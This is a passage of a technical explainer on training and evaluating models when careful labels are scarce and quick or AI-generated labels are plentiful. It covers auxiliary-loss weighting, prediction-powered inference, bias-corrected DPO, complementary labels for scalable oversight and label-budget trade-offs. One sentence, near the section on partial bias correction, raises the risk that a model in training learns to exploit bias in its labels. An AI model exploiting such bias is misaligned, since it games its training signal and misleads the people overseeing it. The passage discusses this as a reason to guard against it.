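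The main experiment used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Identifying the species takes an ornithologist, but anyone can describe the colour of a bird's head or the shape of its bill. The experiment used 312 such attributes as auxiliary targets for every training photograph and varied the number of species labels. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that the network classified correctly by species.

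| Training method | 1,000 species labels | 2,000 | All 5,994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 35.5 | 54.8 | 75.2 |
| Equal weights on all attributes | 41.5 | 55.4 | 70.2 |
| Dropping conflicting gradients | 42.6 | 55.7 | 71.3 |
| AuxiLearn, one weight per loss | 41.7 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| AuxiLearn, small network combining the losses | 47.1 | 59.0 | 74.9 |

With equal weights, the attributes added six points when each species had five labels and about half a point when each had ten. With all the labels, roughly 30 per species, they subtracted five points. The formula for the best λ predicts this pattern, though the cause here is probably competition for the shared features more than bias in the attributes.

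The best version of AuxiLearn was much more accurate when labels were scarce and almost no less accurate when they were plentiful. But learning one weight per loss did no better than weighting the losses equally. The gain came from more flexible versions, in which a small network combines all the losses for a photograph into one, in effect giving each photograph its own weights. The gain also depended on the weights changing during training. Retraining the model from scratch with the combining network frozen in its best state reduced average accuracy from 46.7 to 40 per cent.

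AuxiLearn needed few labels to adjust the weights. Setting aside 20 photographs worked best, and anything from 10 to 50 gave similar results. However, the researchers also used a separate validation set of 2,897 photographs with species labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. That is nearly three times the 1,000 fine labels in the smallest training set, and a project short of fine labels would not have them.

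### Do tuned fixed weights do as well?

Two studies from 2022 suggest that much of the reported benefit of elaborate methods came from weak baselines. Kurin and colleagues found that neither PCGrad nor several similar methods consistently beat a plain, unweighted sum of the losses when training used standard safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping. On celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train as the plain sum. On ten simulated robot tasks, the plain sum matched PCGrad once the researchers had stabilised the training, although earlier work had found PCGrad clearly better.

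They suggest that when the specialised methods help, it is because they stop the network from fitting the training data too closely. If so, simpler techniques can do the same.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the fixed weights on the tasks' losses and plotted the best trade-offs between tasks. When the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), fixed weights can reach every optimal trade-off, so no method can beat a well-chosen set of weights. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, but in translation from English into French and Chinese, specialised multi-task methods still achieved only trade-offs that fixed weights had already reached.

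The most relevant test paired 40.9 million English–French examples with 610,000 English–Romanian ones. This difference in quantity resembles the one between coarse and fine labels, although neither language's labels are coarser than the other's. A fixed 30:70 split between the two tasks gave the best results on both languages. The specialised methods ended up weighting the tasks nearly equally and translated new sentences significantly worse.

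Xin and colleagues also show how easily a false improvement can arise. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of starting rate changed the best result six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with a different random seed. Repeating a comparison with several seeds therefore doesn't prove that a new method is better.

The remaining difficulty is finding good fixed weights. A developer with one coarse loss can try seven values of λ in seven training runs, but trying every combination of weights for 312 losses is impossible. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took the weights that specialised methods had produced during training and kept them fixed in a new run. The results were competitive but could be less stable. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) found that good fixed weights tend to give the tasks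 gradients of similar length, and used such patterns to choose weights without a full search. That may suit projects in which every task matters, but a developer who needs only the fine judgement has no particular reason to give the coarse gradient equal strength.

Most of these comparisons measured performance on all tasks together, so they don't refute AuxiLearn's results for a single target with few labels. With one or two coarse labels, though, a more complicated method should have to beat the obvious baseline, a search over fixed weights.

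### Keeping the features apart

Reducing λ weakens the influence of the coarse labels everywhere. Another remedy is to limit which features they can change. *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (Chang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the same bird photographs, each labelled with its order (13 classes), family (38) and species (200). Species determines order and family, so the coarse labels contained no errors and added no information. Any harm therefore had to come from training on them.

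The researchers first trained a network on order and family together. Raising the weight on family, the finer label, improved its predictions of order, but raising the weight on order made its predictions of family steadily worse. Their explanation is that the small local details that separate finer groups also help with the coarser label, while the features learned for the coarser label don't help separate the finer groups.

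A single network trained on all three labels with fully shared features classified species correctly 74.2 per cent of the time. When each label had its own network, species accuracy was 78.3 per cent. Chang and colleagues then went back to a single network but divided its last layer of features into three groups, one per head, which raised its species accuracy to 77.5 per cent.

In the final version, the heads for order and family could also use the finer groups of features, but a *gradient controller* prevented the coarse losses from changing those features. Species accuracy was 78.0 per cent. Compared with fully shared features, accuracy rose from 95.4 to 96.4 per cent on order and from 87.7 to 90.4 per cent on family.

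Separating the features removed nearly all of the harm to the species judgement, but the coarse labels still didn't make that judgement better than a separate network's. On similar collections of aircraft and cars, the final version beat the separate networks by 0.3 and 0.5 points on the finest label. Since the coarse labels added no data, we can't tell from the experiment whether separation would also preserve the gain from a million additional thumbs-ups. Separation might well reduce that gain, which depends on shared features.

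Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, also used finer labels to help predict coarser ones. They trained models on 13,937 decisions of UK employment tribunals to predict one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or something else. The auxiliary labels came from a language model, which had sorted the decisions into up to 11 detailed outcomes, such as a claim dismissed because it came too late.

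The researchers varied the number of auxiliary categories and measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. The model scored 50.6 with no auxiliary task, 50.0 with six categories, 50.7 with eight and 52.7 with 11, so only the most detailed labels clearly helped. On a second measure, which gives more weight to common outcomes, eight categories did as well as 11.

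The best weight on the auxiliary loss was about 0.4. Above 0.45, results became less reliable, and Sójka and colleagues suggest that negative transfer was the reason. Even labels more detailed than the target can therefore get too much weight, perhaps in this case because the language model that produced them made mistakes.

They also fine-tuned Gemma-4 26B, a much larger language model, to write out the outcome. Asking it for the detailed outcome as well raised the score from 57.2 to 59.2. When the prompt also named the judge, the score was 60.1 with or without the detailed outcome. These are single training runs, so the differences could partly be chance.

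### Why gradients cannot show which label is right

Coarse and fine gradients can conflict because the coarse labels are biased or because they correct an error the model has learned from too few fine labels. Suppose quick readers overrate long essays. Their ratings push the model to reward length, and the teacher's marks push against it. Suppose instead that the teacher has marked only a few essays about climate policy, all of them bad. The model begins to treat the topic as a fault, and many quick ratings push against that error. The two gradients could be the same in both cases, for example (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Dropping the coarse gradient would keep the model from learning the length bias in the first case, but it would remove the correction in the second.

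Even when the gradients from the coarse and fine labels agree, the model may be learning the wrong thing. If the good essays among the few the teacher marked happen to be long and the bad ones short, both kinds of label will teach the model to reward length, although the teacher doesn't care about length. No conflict will appear in training. Conflict can also fail to appear when a solution reaches the right answer by wrong steps and nobody has marked the steps.

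Experiments confirm that conflict is a poor guide to performance on new items. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, turned the 20 groups of classes in CIFAR-100 into separate tasks and trained networks on a target task together with different random sets of the others. More conflict made the target's training loss harder to minimise, but conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on test images. When the target task was telling kinds of fish apart, the set of other tasks with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

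In another experiment, they added either correctly labelled pictures of clothing or the same pictures with randomly shuffled labels. The correct labels improved accuracy on the target task and the shuffled ones reduced it. In both cases, several properties of training that researchers have linked to good performance, such as how sharply the loss rises around the solution, looked at least as good as in training on the target task alone. A developer could not have used those measurements to tell that the shuffled labels were worthless.

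A direct test compares a model trained with the coarse labels to one trained without them, on held-out items with fine labels. Tuning λ on the training items instead would be useless, because the fine training loss is lowest when the coarse labels have no influence. When Navon and colleagues tuned the weights on training data in a small regression problem, the auxiliary weights shrank towards zero and the model lost the benefit of a helpful auxiliary task. When they used held-out data, the method gave less weight to noisier and more biased auxiliary labels.

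Detecting harm reliably takes more held-out labels than adjusting the weights does. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10 per cent of items. With *m* held-out items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.1/m), or 3.2 percentage points for 100 items and 1 point for 1,000. A developer with 100 held-out labels would probably notice a loss of seven points but could easily miss a loss of two. A developer who also used those labels to choose λ needs a separate set for the final comparison, because the chosen value will partly fit chance patterns in the first set.

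The held-out items must also include enough cases that a bias could affect. If only five of 100 held-out essays are long, a model could misjudge all five and still have the better average score, so it is worth having the teacher mark more long essays and scoring the model on them separately.

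## Can a few fine labels correct the errors of many coarse ones?

A developer can use a few hundred careful scores to measure the bias in a large set of quick ones, then subtract it. This works for averages, such as the average quality of the essays a model writes. It can also work for training, because each training step follows an average of gradients. The correction helps more when the quick scores closely track the careful ones from item to item.

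### A ladder of labels

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a general scheme of this kind in *Semi-supervised learning from side information* (2016). The developer orders the labels z¹, z² and so on, each rarer and more expensive than the one before, ending with y, the judgement the developer wants. For essays, z¹ might be a score after a five-second glance, z² a score after ten minutes' reading, and y the teacher's score after two hours.

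In the simpler version, the developer trains a predictor at each rung to predict the next. Most of the training then relies on the plentiful labels, and the teacher's scores are needed only for the last step. But a bias at one rung can carry over to the next, and a few of the teacher's scores may not be enough to correct it.

In the other version, the fine labels correct the coarse ones without bias, so the result is right on average no matter how inaccurate the coarse labels are.

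### What 200 careful scores are worth

The simplest case has two rungs and a single number to estimate: the average score the teacher would give to all the essays. Let y be the teacher's score for an essay and f the quick score. Since y = f + (y − f) for every essay,

average of y = average of f + average of (y − f)

The average of f needs only quick scores, so the developer can compute it over a large random sample of N essays. The average of (y − f) needs both scores, and the developer computes it over a separate random sample of n essays. Both sample averages are right in expectation, so their sum is too. The samples are independent, so the variances add:

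Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Suppose there are 10,000 quick scores and 200 careful ones from the teacher. The teacher's scores have variance 1, the quick scores have variance 0.75, and the gap between them has variance 0.25. The variance of the estimate is then 0.75/10,000 + 0.25/200 = 0.001325. With the teacher's 200 scores alone, it would be 1/200 = 0.005. Reaching 0.001325 without the quick scores would take about 755 teacher's scores, nearly four times as many.

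Almost all the remaining variance comes from the 200 essays on which the developer measured the gap. Increasing the number of quick scores from 10,000 to a million would raise the equivalent from 755 to just under 800, and adding more could not raise it past 800.

A bias that is the same for every essay does no harm. If all quick scores were 0.8 points higher, the measured gap would shift by 0.8 and the variance would not change.

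Adding a middle rung can help, because the average of y also equals the average of z¹, plus the average of (z² − z¹), plus the average of (y − z²). Suppose 1,000 essays have both a quick score and a ten-minute score. If the gap between those two has variance 0.15, and the gap between the ten-minute score and the teacher's has variance 0.1, the total variance is

0.75/10,000 + 0.15/1,000 + 0.1/200 = 0.000725

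With separate samples for the three averages, the same 200 teacher's scores are now worth about 1,380.

The two-rung formula is an old one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They let f be the prediction of any machine-learning model, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and showed how to compute confidence intervals that stay valid however poor the predictions are. In the two-rung example, the 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.07, compared with plus or minus 0.14 from the teacher's scores alone.

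The basic version of the method is valid only if the essays with careful scores are a random sample from the same population as the rest. If the teacher marks only the essays that look suspicious, the measured gap will be the gap for those essays. The model that produces f must also not have been trained on the fine labels used to correct it, because its errors on those items would look smaller than its errors elsewhere. A project that uses fine labels for both training and correction has to split them into separate sets.

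Individual scores can still be wrong when their average is correct. If quick readers overrate long essays by a point and underrate short ones by a point, and half the essays are long, the average gap is zero, so the correction changes nothing and every score is still off by a point. The developer can correct long and short essays separately, but if only 20 of the 200 careful scores are for long essays, the correction for long essays has to be estimated from those 20.

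### When the coarse scores make things worse

One might think an additional signal can only help, since the fine labels will correct whatever is wrong with it. But the correction is itself an estimate, and a poor signal makes it noisier. Suppose the quick scores have variance 0.5 and nothing to do with the teacher's. The gap then has variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the estimate has variance

0.5/10,000 + 1.5/200 = 0.00755

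This is half as much again as the 0.005 from the teacher's scores alone. The 200 careful scores are now worth only 132.

Even quick scores that rank the essays perfectly can do harm if they are on the wrong scale. If f is always 3y, the gap is −2y, which has variance 4. In general, when there are very many quick scores, the plain correction does worse than no correction if Var(f) is more than twice the covariance of y and f (a measure of how much the two scores rise and fall together).

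The remedy is to give the quick scores a weight, λ. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, use the estimate

average of y over n + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n)

The part in brackets compares two samples from the same population, so its expected value is zero and any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. At λ = 0 the quick scores have no influence, and λ = 1 gives the plain correction. The variance is lowest at

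λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

For the unrelated scores this is 0, so they do no harm. For the scores on the wrong scale it is about a third, which undoes the exaggeration. In the original example it is 0.98, so tuning makes hardly any difference.

In a simulation with 10,000 predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues made f by adding random noise to y, whose variance was 1. When the noise also had variance 1, the tuned estimate clearly beat both alternatives. The gap between f and y then has the same variance as y, so by the formulas the plain correction gains nothing, while a weight of about one half nearly halves the variance. With noise of variance 4, the plain correction would more than quadruple the variance, and the tuned one would cut it by about a fifth.

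The developer has to estimate λ from the same few fine labels, so the guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only for large samples. With 20 fine labels, the estimated λ could be far from the best value.

When λ is set correctly and coarse labels are unlimited, *n* fine labels combined with the coarse ones are as informative as *n*/(1 − ρ²) fine labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the coarse and fine judgements. For yes/no verdicts with both answers equally common, ρ can be calculated from how often the two judges agree.

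| Agreement | Correlation | What 100 fine labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 111 |
| 71% | 0.42 | 121 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 526 |

The automated grader in *GDPval* agrees with experts 66 per cent of the time. If its verdicts fit the table's assumptions, an unlimited supply of them would be worth only 11 extra expert verdicts for every 100. Experts agree with each other 71 per cent of the time, so on the same assumptions unlimited verdicts from a second expert would add only 21. A coarse judge can replace many expert verdicts only if it rarely disagrees with the fine one, and such a judge is hard to find when experts themselves disagree.

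Researchers now use this arithmetic to evaluate language models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the weighted formula to automatic metrics and rates each one by how much human annotation it replaces. That seems a better standard than raw agreement because it accounts for scale and ignores a constant bias.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which earlier human votes influence which models are compared next. Most earlier methods assume no such influence, but it arises when a ranking project collects more votes on whichever pairs are still in doubt. The paper's guarantees hold even if the statistical model of preferences is wrong.

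### Correcting the training itself

The same correction works on a loss. With each loss now an average over its items, the developer minimises

fine loss on n + λ × (coarse loss on N − coarse loss on n)

Subtracting the coarse loss on the n fine-labelled items cancels, in expectation, the bias that the coarse labels add to the training loss. Joint training doesn't subtract this term, so the bias pulls the model towards the wrong answer. The correction requires a coarse label on every fine-labelled item. Both labels must also describe the same quantity, such as which of two answers is better, whereas a model with separate heads can learn from a thumbs-up and a marked-up report together.

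*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to a reference model. The coarse labels are a language model's preferences and the fine ones are a person's. The paper bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The part of this bound due to scarce fine labels grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the two kinds of label disagree and n is the number of fine labels. Cutting disagreement from 40 to 10 per cent therefore cuts the number of fine labels needed to keep this part the same size to a quarter.

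The method also works when the fine labels were collected on a different set of answers, such as an older public dataset. It weights each fine-labelled pair by how much more likely those two answers are under the model that wrote the coarse-labelled answers than under their original source. Pairs typical of the coarse-labelled data therefore count for more, but a few pairs with very large weights can make the correction noisy.

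In one experiment, Xia and colleagues trained a small model with 125 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40 per cent of the preference labels at random to imitate an unreliable judge, then restored the true label for 20 per cent of the pairs. A separate classifier compared each trained model's continuations with those of the model before preference training. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 83.9 per cent of the comparisons, the corrected version won 93.3 per cent, and DPO with every label correct won 96.1 per cent.

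That recovers about three quarters of the loss, but the experiment is a fairly easy test. The "human" labels came from another language model, GPT-4o mini. Random flips add only noise, whereas a real judge may be biased. The comparison also did not include a model trained only on the 20 per cent of pairs with true labels, so it does not show how much the coarse labels contributed.

*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image-generation models. It reports that models trained with synthetic labels for much of the data perform as well as or better than models trained only on human-labelled data.

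### Is it worth removing all of the bias?

The number of fine labels limits how precise an unbiased correction can be. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for training in *ABC-Align*. With n fine labels, any unbiased corrected gradient of this form has a variance of at least S/n, however many coarse labels there are, where S is the variance in the fine-label gradients that the coarse labels cannot account for. The same limit kept 200 careful scores from being worth more than 800.

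Their method gets below the limit by correcting only part of the bias. With very many coarse labels, the best fraction to correct is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias. The formula applies equally to an average. In the essay example S is 0.25 and n is 200, so S/n is 0.00125. If quick scores are 0.8 too high, a is 0.998 and the developer should remove practically all of the measured gap. If they are only 0.02 too high, a is 0.24. Removing a quarter of the gap then gives an expected squared error of 0.0003, compared with 0.00125 for removing all of it. (The best weight on a biased coarse loss, σ²/(n b²), follows the same logic: it too gives the fine labels a share of b²/(b² + σ²/n).)

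Nobody knows B in advance. In this example the measured gap has a standard error of 0.035, so 200 careful scores could not reliably distinguish a bias of 0.02 from none. ABC-Align adjusts the fraction during training, using estimates from each batch. The theory guarantees that, over a long run, this does nearly as well as the best fixed fraction.

Frankel and colleagues used the method to train reward models, which learn from preferences to score another model's answers, and to train language models directly. They report that it works better than earlier corrections when human labels are scarce. Their largest experiments used a model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

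Partial correction minimises total error by leaving some bias in. A developer who worries more about bias than random error, for instance because a model in training might learn to exploit bias, could reasonably prefer the noisier, unbiased version. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant in which the remaining bias shrinks to zero as training goes on.

### When an expert can only rule an answer out

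All these corrections need someone who can make the fine judgement. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. Ruling out one option in this way gives a *complementary label*, which is correct but coarse because it leaves several answers open.

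Suppose each question has K options, exactly one of them right, and an expert has ruled out one wrong option. Let q be the share of questions on which an AI system chose the option that the expert ruled out. When the system is right, it never chose that option. When it is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the expert ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). So q equals the error rate divided by K − 1, which gives

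accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q

If a system picks the ruled-out option on 10 per cent of four-option questions, we can calculate that its accuracy is 70 per cent without knowing any of the right answers.

The step that uses 1/(K − 1) assumes that the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Yin and colleagues ensure this by assigning a specialist to each option and sending each question to one specialist at random, who says whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one.

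The formula would no longer be valid if experts chose which option to rule out. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time. If experts rule out the most obviously absurd option, and the system picks that option in only a tenth of its errors, q is 0.03 and the estimated accuracy is 91 per cent. If they rule out the most tempting wrong option, and the system picks it in half of its errors, q is 0.15 and the estimate falls to 55 per cent.

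Complementary labels are also much less informative. Ruling out all K − 1 wrong options on one question identifies the answer, so together those labels are worth one ordinary label. Spread over different questions, they are worth less. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

of them, where A is the system's accuracy. With four options and 70 per cent accuracy this is 3.9. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy it is 71, so the method is weakest on hard questions with many options, where ordinary labels may be hardest to get.

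Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds of label by estimating the accuracy from each and averaging the estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. With four options, 70 per cent accuracy, 100 ordinary labels and 300 complementary ones, the ordinary estimate gets a weight of 0.56. The standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points with the ordinary labels alone to 3.4, the same as 178 ordinary labels would give. They also derive a maximum-likelihood estimate, the accuracy that makes both sets of labels most probable, which gives almost the same results.

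They tested this on standard multiple-choice benchmarks by generating complementary labels from the known answers. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the typical error was 2.4 points with 300 ordinary labels and 1.8 after adding nine times as many complementary ones. Across five tests, the inverse-variance estimate differed from the accuracy on the full dataset by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. But it did worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it was off by 5.6 points and the ordinary labels alone by 4.7.

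Another experiment used complementary labels to improve AI systems with two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow. In both, a language model designs and revises workflows made of several model calls, guided by the workflows' scores on a small set of questions. With scores computed from complementary labels, both programs found workflows that beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the classification of medical abstracts. The experiment does not show how much better ordinary labels would have done, because it compared the results only with hand-designed workflows.

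Yin and colleagues tried both the estimated accuracy and the plain share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option, and reported whichever did better. With ADAS, using the plain share led to 47.2 per cent accuracy on GPQA, and using the estimated accuracy led to 42.4 per cent. On the medical abstracts, the plain share led to 61.6 per cent and the estimated accuracy to 67.8 per cent. They attribute these differences to the conversion from plain share to estimated accuracy, which magnifies noise. But the conversion magnifies real differences by the same factor, so both scores rank any set of workflows identically. The results must therefore differ either by chance or because programs like ADAS respond to the size of the scores as well as their order.

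None of these experiments used labels from real specialists. In practice, experts may be unsure or mistaken, and their fields may overlap. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and a request for a marked-up report doesn't come with one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could take this form, such as when engineers tracing a fault each confirm that their own component isn't the source. The formula would still require picking engineers at random, whereas a team in a hurry would start with the component it suspects most.

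## Is it better to buy many quick judgements or a few careful ones?

At the same hourly wage, one of the teacher's marked-up reports costs more than a thousand times as much as a five-second rating. Quick judgements are usually the better purchase when the labelling budget is small, and careful ones when it is large. With a medium-sized budget, buying both worked better than buying either alone in some experiments but not in others.

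### Quick and slow answers from the same people

Evans and colleagues ran an early test of the idea, in which volunteers gave quick answers and revised them as they had more time. In one task, Fermi estimation, the volunteers worked out rough quantities in their heads, such as the driving distance from London to Amsterdam, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether claims by American politicians were true, and could search the web. The time limits for the quick, medium and slow answers were 15, 60 and 180 seconds for the estimates and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for the political claims.

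The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgements by 619 people on 2,379 questions. The political data contained 7,974 judgements by 594 people on 1,769 claims. The researchers relied on volunteers because they could not find a way to pay online workers that discouraged them both from lazily answering 50 per cent and from looking up the Fermi answers.

The goal was to predict the probability that a particular person would give in their slow judgement. The researchers removed most of the slow judgements from the training data to imitate a project that can afford only a few. In the most severe version, 90 per cent of the answers kept only the quick judgement, 7 per cent kept the quick and medium ones, and 3 per cent kept all three. That left fewer than 200 slow judgements for the Fermi task. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out slow judgements.

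| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 10% | Fermi, 3% | Politics, all | Politics, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The regression fitted a trend over time to everyone's answers to a question, regardless of who gave them or what the question was about. Matrix factorisation, a standard technique for recommending films, uses similarities between people and between questions. The neural network was meant to learn features of people and questions, but it barely beat guessing 50 per cent on the Fermi task.

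With 3 per cent of the slow labels, the regression kept 60 per cent of its advantage over always guessing 50 per cent on the Fermi questions. Collecting labels in those proportions would take at most 26 seconds per question on average, compared with 255 seconds for all three answers. But Evans and colleagues report no model trained on the slow labels alone, so the experiment can't show how much the quick labels contributed.

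The quick judgements probably did help these particular methods. Fewer than 200 slow judgements cover fewer than one in ten of the questions, and a method that ignores the wording has no information about a question nobody has answered. A language model can use the wording. Evans and colleagues calculated that a method given the right answers, which predicted the average slow probability for true statements and for false ones, would have an error of 0.111 on the Fermi questions and 0.112 on the political claims. Its error on the political claims is lower than that of every method they trained. Some of what the quick judgements supplied in 2018 could therefore come from a current model's knowledge.

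The design also revealed little about how well a person's quick answer predicts the same person's slow one. The researchers removed the matching quick answer from the training data for four out of five slow judgements in the test set, so the methods mostly relied on other people's answers.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground. The quick and slow answers were too alike, partly because people could stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. People's quick answers may also have anchored their slow ones. Differences in skill were hard to distinguish from noise, since half the participants answered five questions or fewer. There were also too few questions for a method to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The researchers recommended tasks on which each extra bit of work improves the answer a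 little, labels richer than a single probability, and far more questions, most of them with quick judgements only.

### Weak labels at ten cents and good ones at a dollar

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compares ways of spending a fixed budget on labels. The researchers turned standard language benchmarks into yes/no questions, such as whether a given ending fits a passage. A high-quality label was the benchmark's own answer, priced at $1. A weak label came from a language model with half a billion parameters and was priced at $0.10. These prices are notional, and the researchers have in mind labels that cost far more than a dollar.

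They trained Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on weak labels until its performance on held-out weak labels stopped improving, and then on high-quality labels for different questions. The held-out labels counted towards the budget. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three benchmarks. The last column shows the results with two worked examples in the prompt, which didn't change the best mixes.

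| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money | Accuracy with examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. In the *quantity-dominant* regime, with budgets up to about $64, the best plan spends everything on weak labels. In the *quality-dominant* regime, from about $1,024, it spends everything on high-quality labels. In the *mixed* regime between them, it buys both. These boundaries come from an average over five benchmarks. At $1,025, 30 per cent of the labels were still weak, but this is a small exception because they took up only about 4 per cent of the money.

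Mallen and Belrose also repeated the analysis with weak labels priced at $0.50 and $0.01, and from their results we can calculate how much was gained by mixing weak and high-quality labels. With a budget of $257, the mixture reached 77 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 74 per cent for weak labels alone and at most 63 per cent for high-quality labels alone. With $1,025, the mixture reached 82 per cent and high-quality labels alone reached 80. Accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so only the mixture's gain over high-quality labels at $257 is clearly larger than chance.

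Training with two worked examples in the prompt reduced even that gain. High-quality labels alone then reached 73 per cent at $257, though results varied widely between runs, while the best mixture stayed at 77 per cent.

The small model that produced the weak labels was trained on 8,000 correct answers, which would cost $8,000 at the study's price of $1 each. The weak labels are therefore best seen as a stand-in for cheap human labels, which may have a different pattern of mistakes.

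### Why a mixture wins only in the middle

Even a label that is often wrong moves the model in the right direction on average. Suppose a yes/no label is right with probability *a*, its errors are random, and both answers are equally common. As evidence, it is then worth roughly

(2a − 1)²

of a correct label. At 75 per cent accuracy this is a quarter, so at a tenth of the price weak labels provide 2.5 times as much evidence per dollar. At 66 per cent they only break even. (The statistical corrections don't assume that errors are random, which is why an unlimited supply of verdicts with 66 per cent agreement added so little there.)

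Weak labels stop being good value when the errors they share start to matter more than the random ones. Suppose again that the model has to learn a single number. Both kinds of label have random variance σ², the coarse ones also have a shared bias *b*, and one careful label costs as much as *r* coarse ones. With the best weights, *n* careful labels and *m* coarse ones give an expected squared error of

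1 / (n/σ² + 1/(b² + σ²/m))

For a fixed budget, this is lowest when

m = (√r − 1) × σ²/b²

This number doesn't depend on the budget. A developer who can't afford that many coarse labels should spend the whole budget on them, and one who can should buy that many and spend the rest on careful labels. With σ = 2, a bias of b = 0.2 points and coarse labels at a tenth of the price of careful ones, the number is 216. With a bias of one point, it is about nine.

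A real model has many quantities to learn, so the numbers will be much larger, but Mallen and Belrose's results roughly follow this pattern. As the budget rose from $65 to $4,097, the best amount to spend on weak labels went from $65 to about $120, then about $40, then nothing. According to the formula, it is always worth buying a few weak labels, but with thousands of high-quality labels their effect would be too small to detect.

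The formula also implies that when coarse labels are very cheap, the developer should buy more of them but spend less of the budget on them. If the price of a coarse label falls from a tenth of the price of a careful label to a hundredth, the best number of coarse labels in the example rises from 216 to 900, while their total cost falls from $21.60 to $9. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, cutting the price of a weak label from $0.10 to $0.01 raised accuracy at the smallest budgets but made no difference at budgets of $257 or more.

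### Why larger models need fewer weak labels

Training on a few hundred questions makes a language model better at answering unrelated ones. Mallen and Belrose infer that the model mostly knew the answers already, and that training taught it to report them. Weak labels help with this because they show the model what the task is. A larger model tends to need fewer examples, so a small set of high-quality labels can teach it the task too, and the mixed regime, where combining weak and high-quality labels works best, moves to lower budgets.

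They tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, using weak labels that were 70.2 per cent accurate. Even 1,024 high-quality labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten high-quality labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Weak labels were not worth buying for that model at any budget they could test.

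Mallen and Belrose regard this as weak evidence, because GPT-4o-mini had already received further training that may have made such questions easy for it. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. If the trend has continued, a current model should need hardly any weak labels for a task it can already do, though it would still have to learn what a particular judge values.

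### Buying labels for language models since 2025

Cheap labels now often come from language models. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the price of a human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 and a model annotation at $0.001 to $0.01, so one human label costs as much as 50 to 1,000 model labels.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal sums on human and synthetic preferences between two answers. A human preference cost an estimated $1.30. A synthetic example, in which language models wrote the conversation and chose the better answer, cost one or two cents. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on these preferences, first by imitating the preferred answers and then with DPO. Another language model judged how often each trained model's answers beat reference answers.

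Synthetic examples gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and adding more after that either didn't help or made the model worse. Human preferences overtook synthetic examples on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models, and they never did on summarisation.

Dividing $13,000 between the two kinds of data did not help either. On summaries, Llama-3.1 8B won 52 to 56 per cent of its comparisons after training on mixtures, compared with 59 per cent after training on human preferences alone and up to 72 per cent after training on synthetic examples alone.

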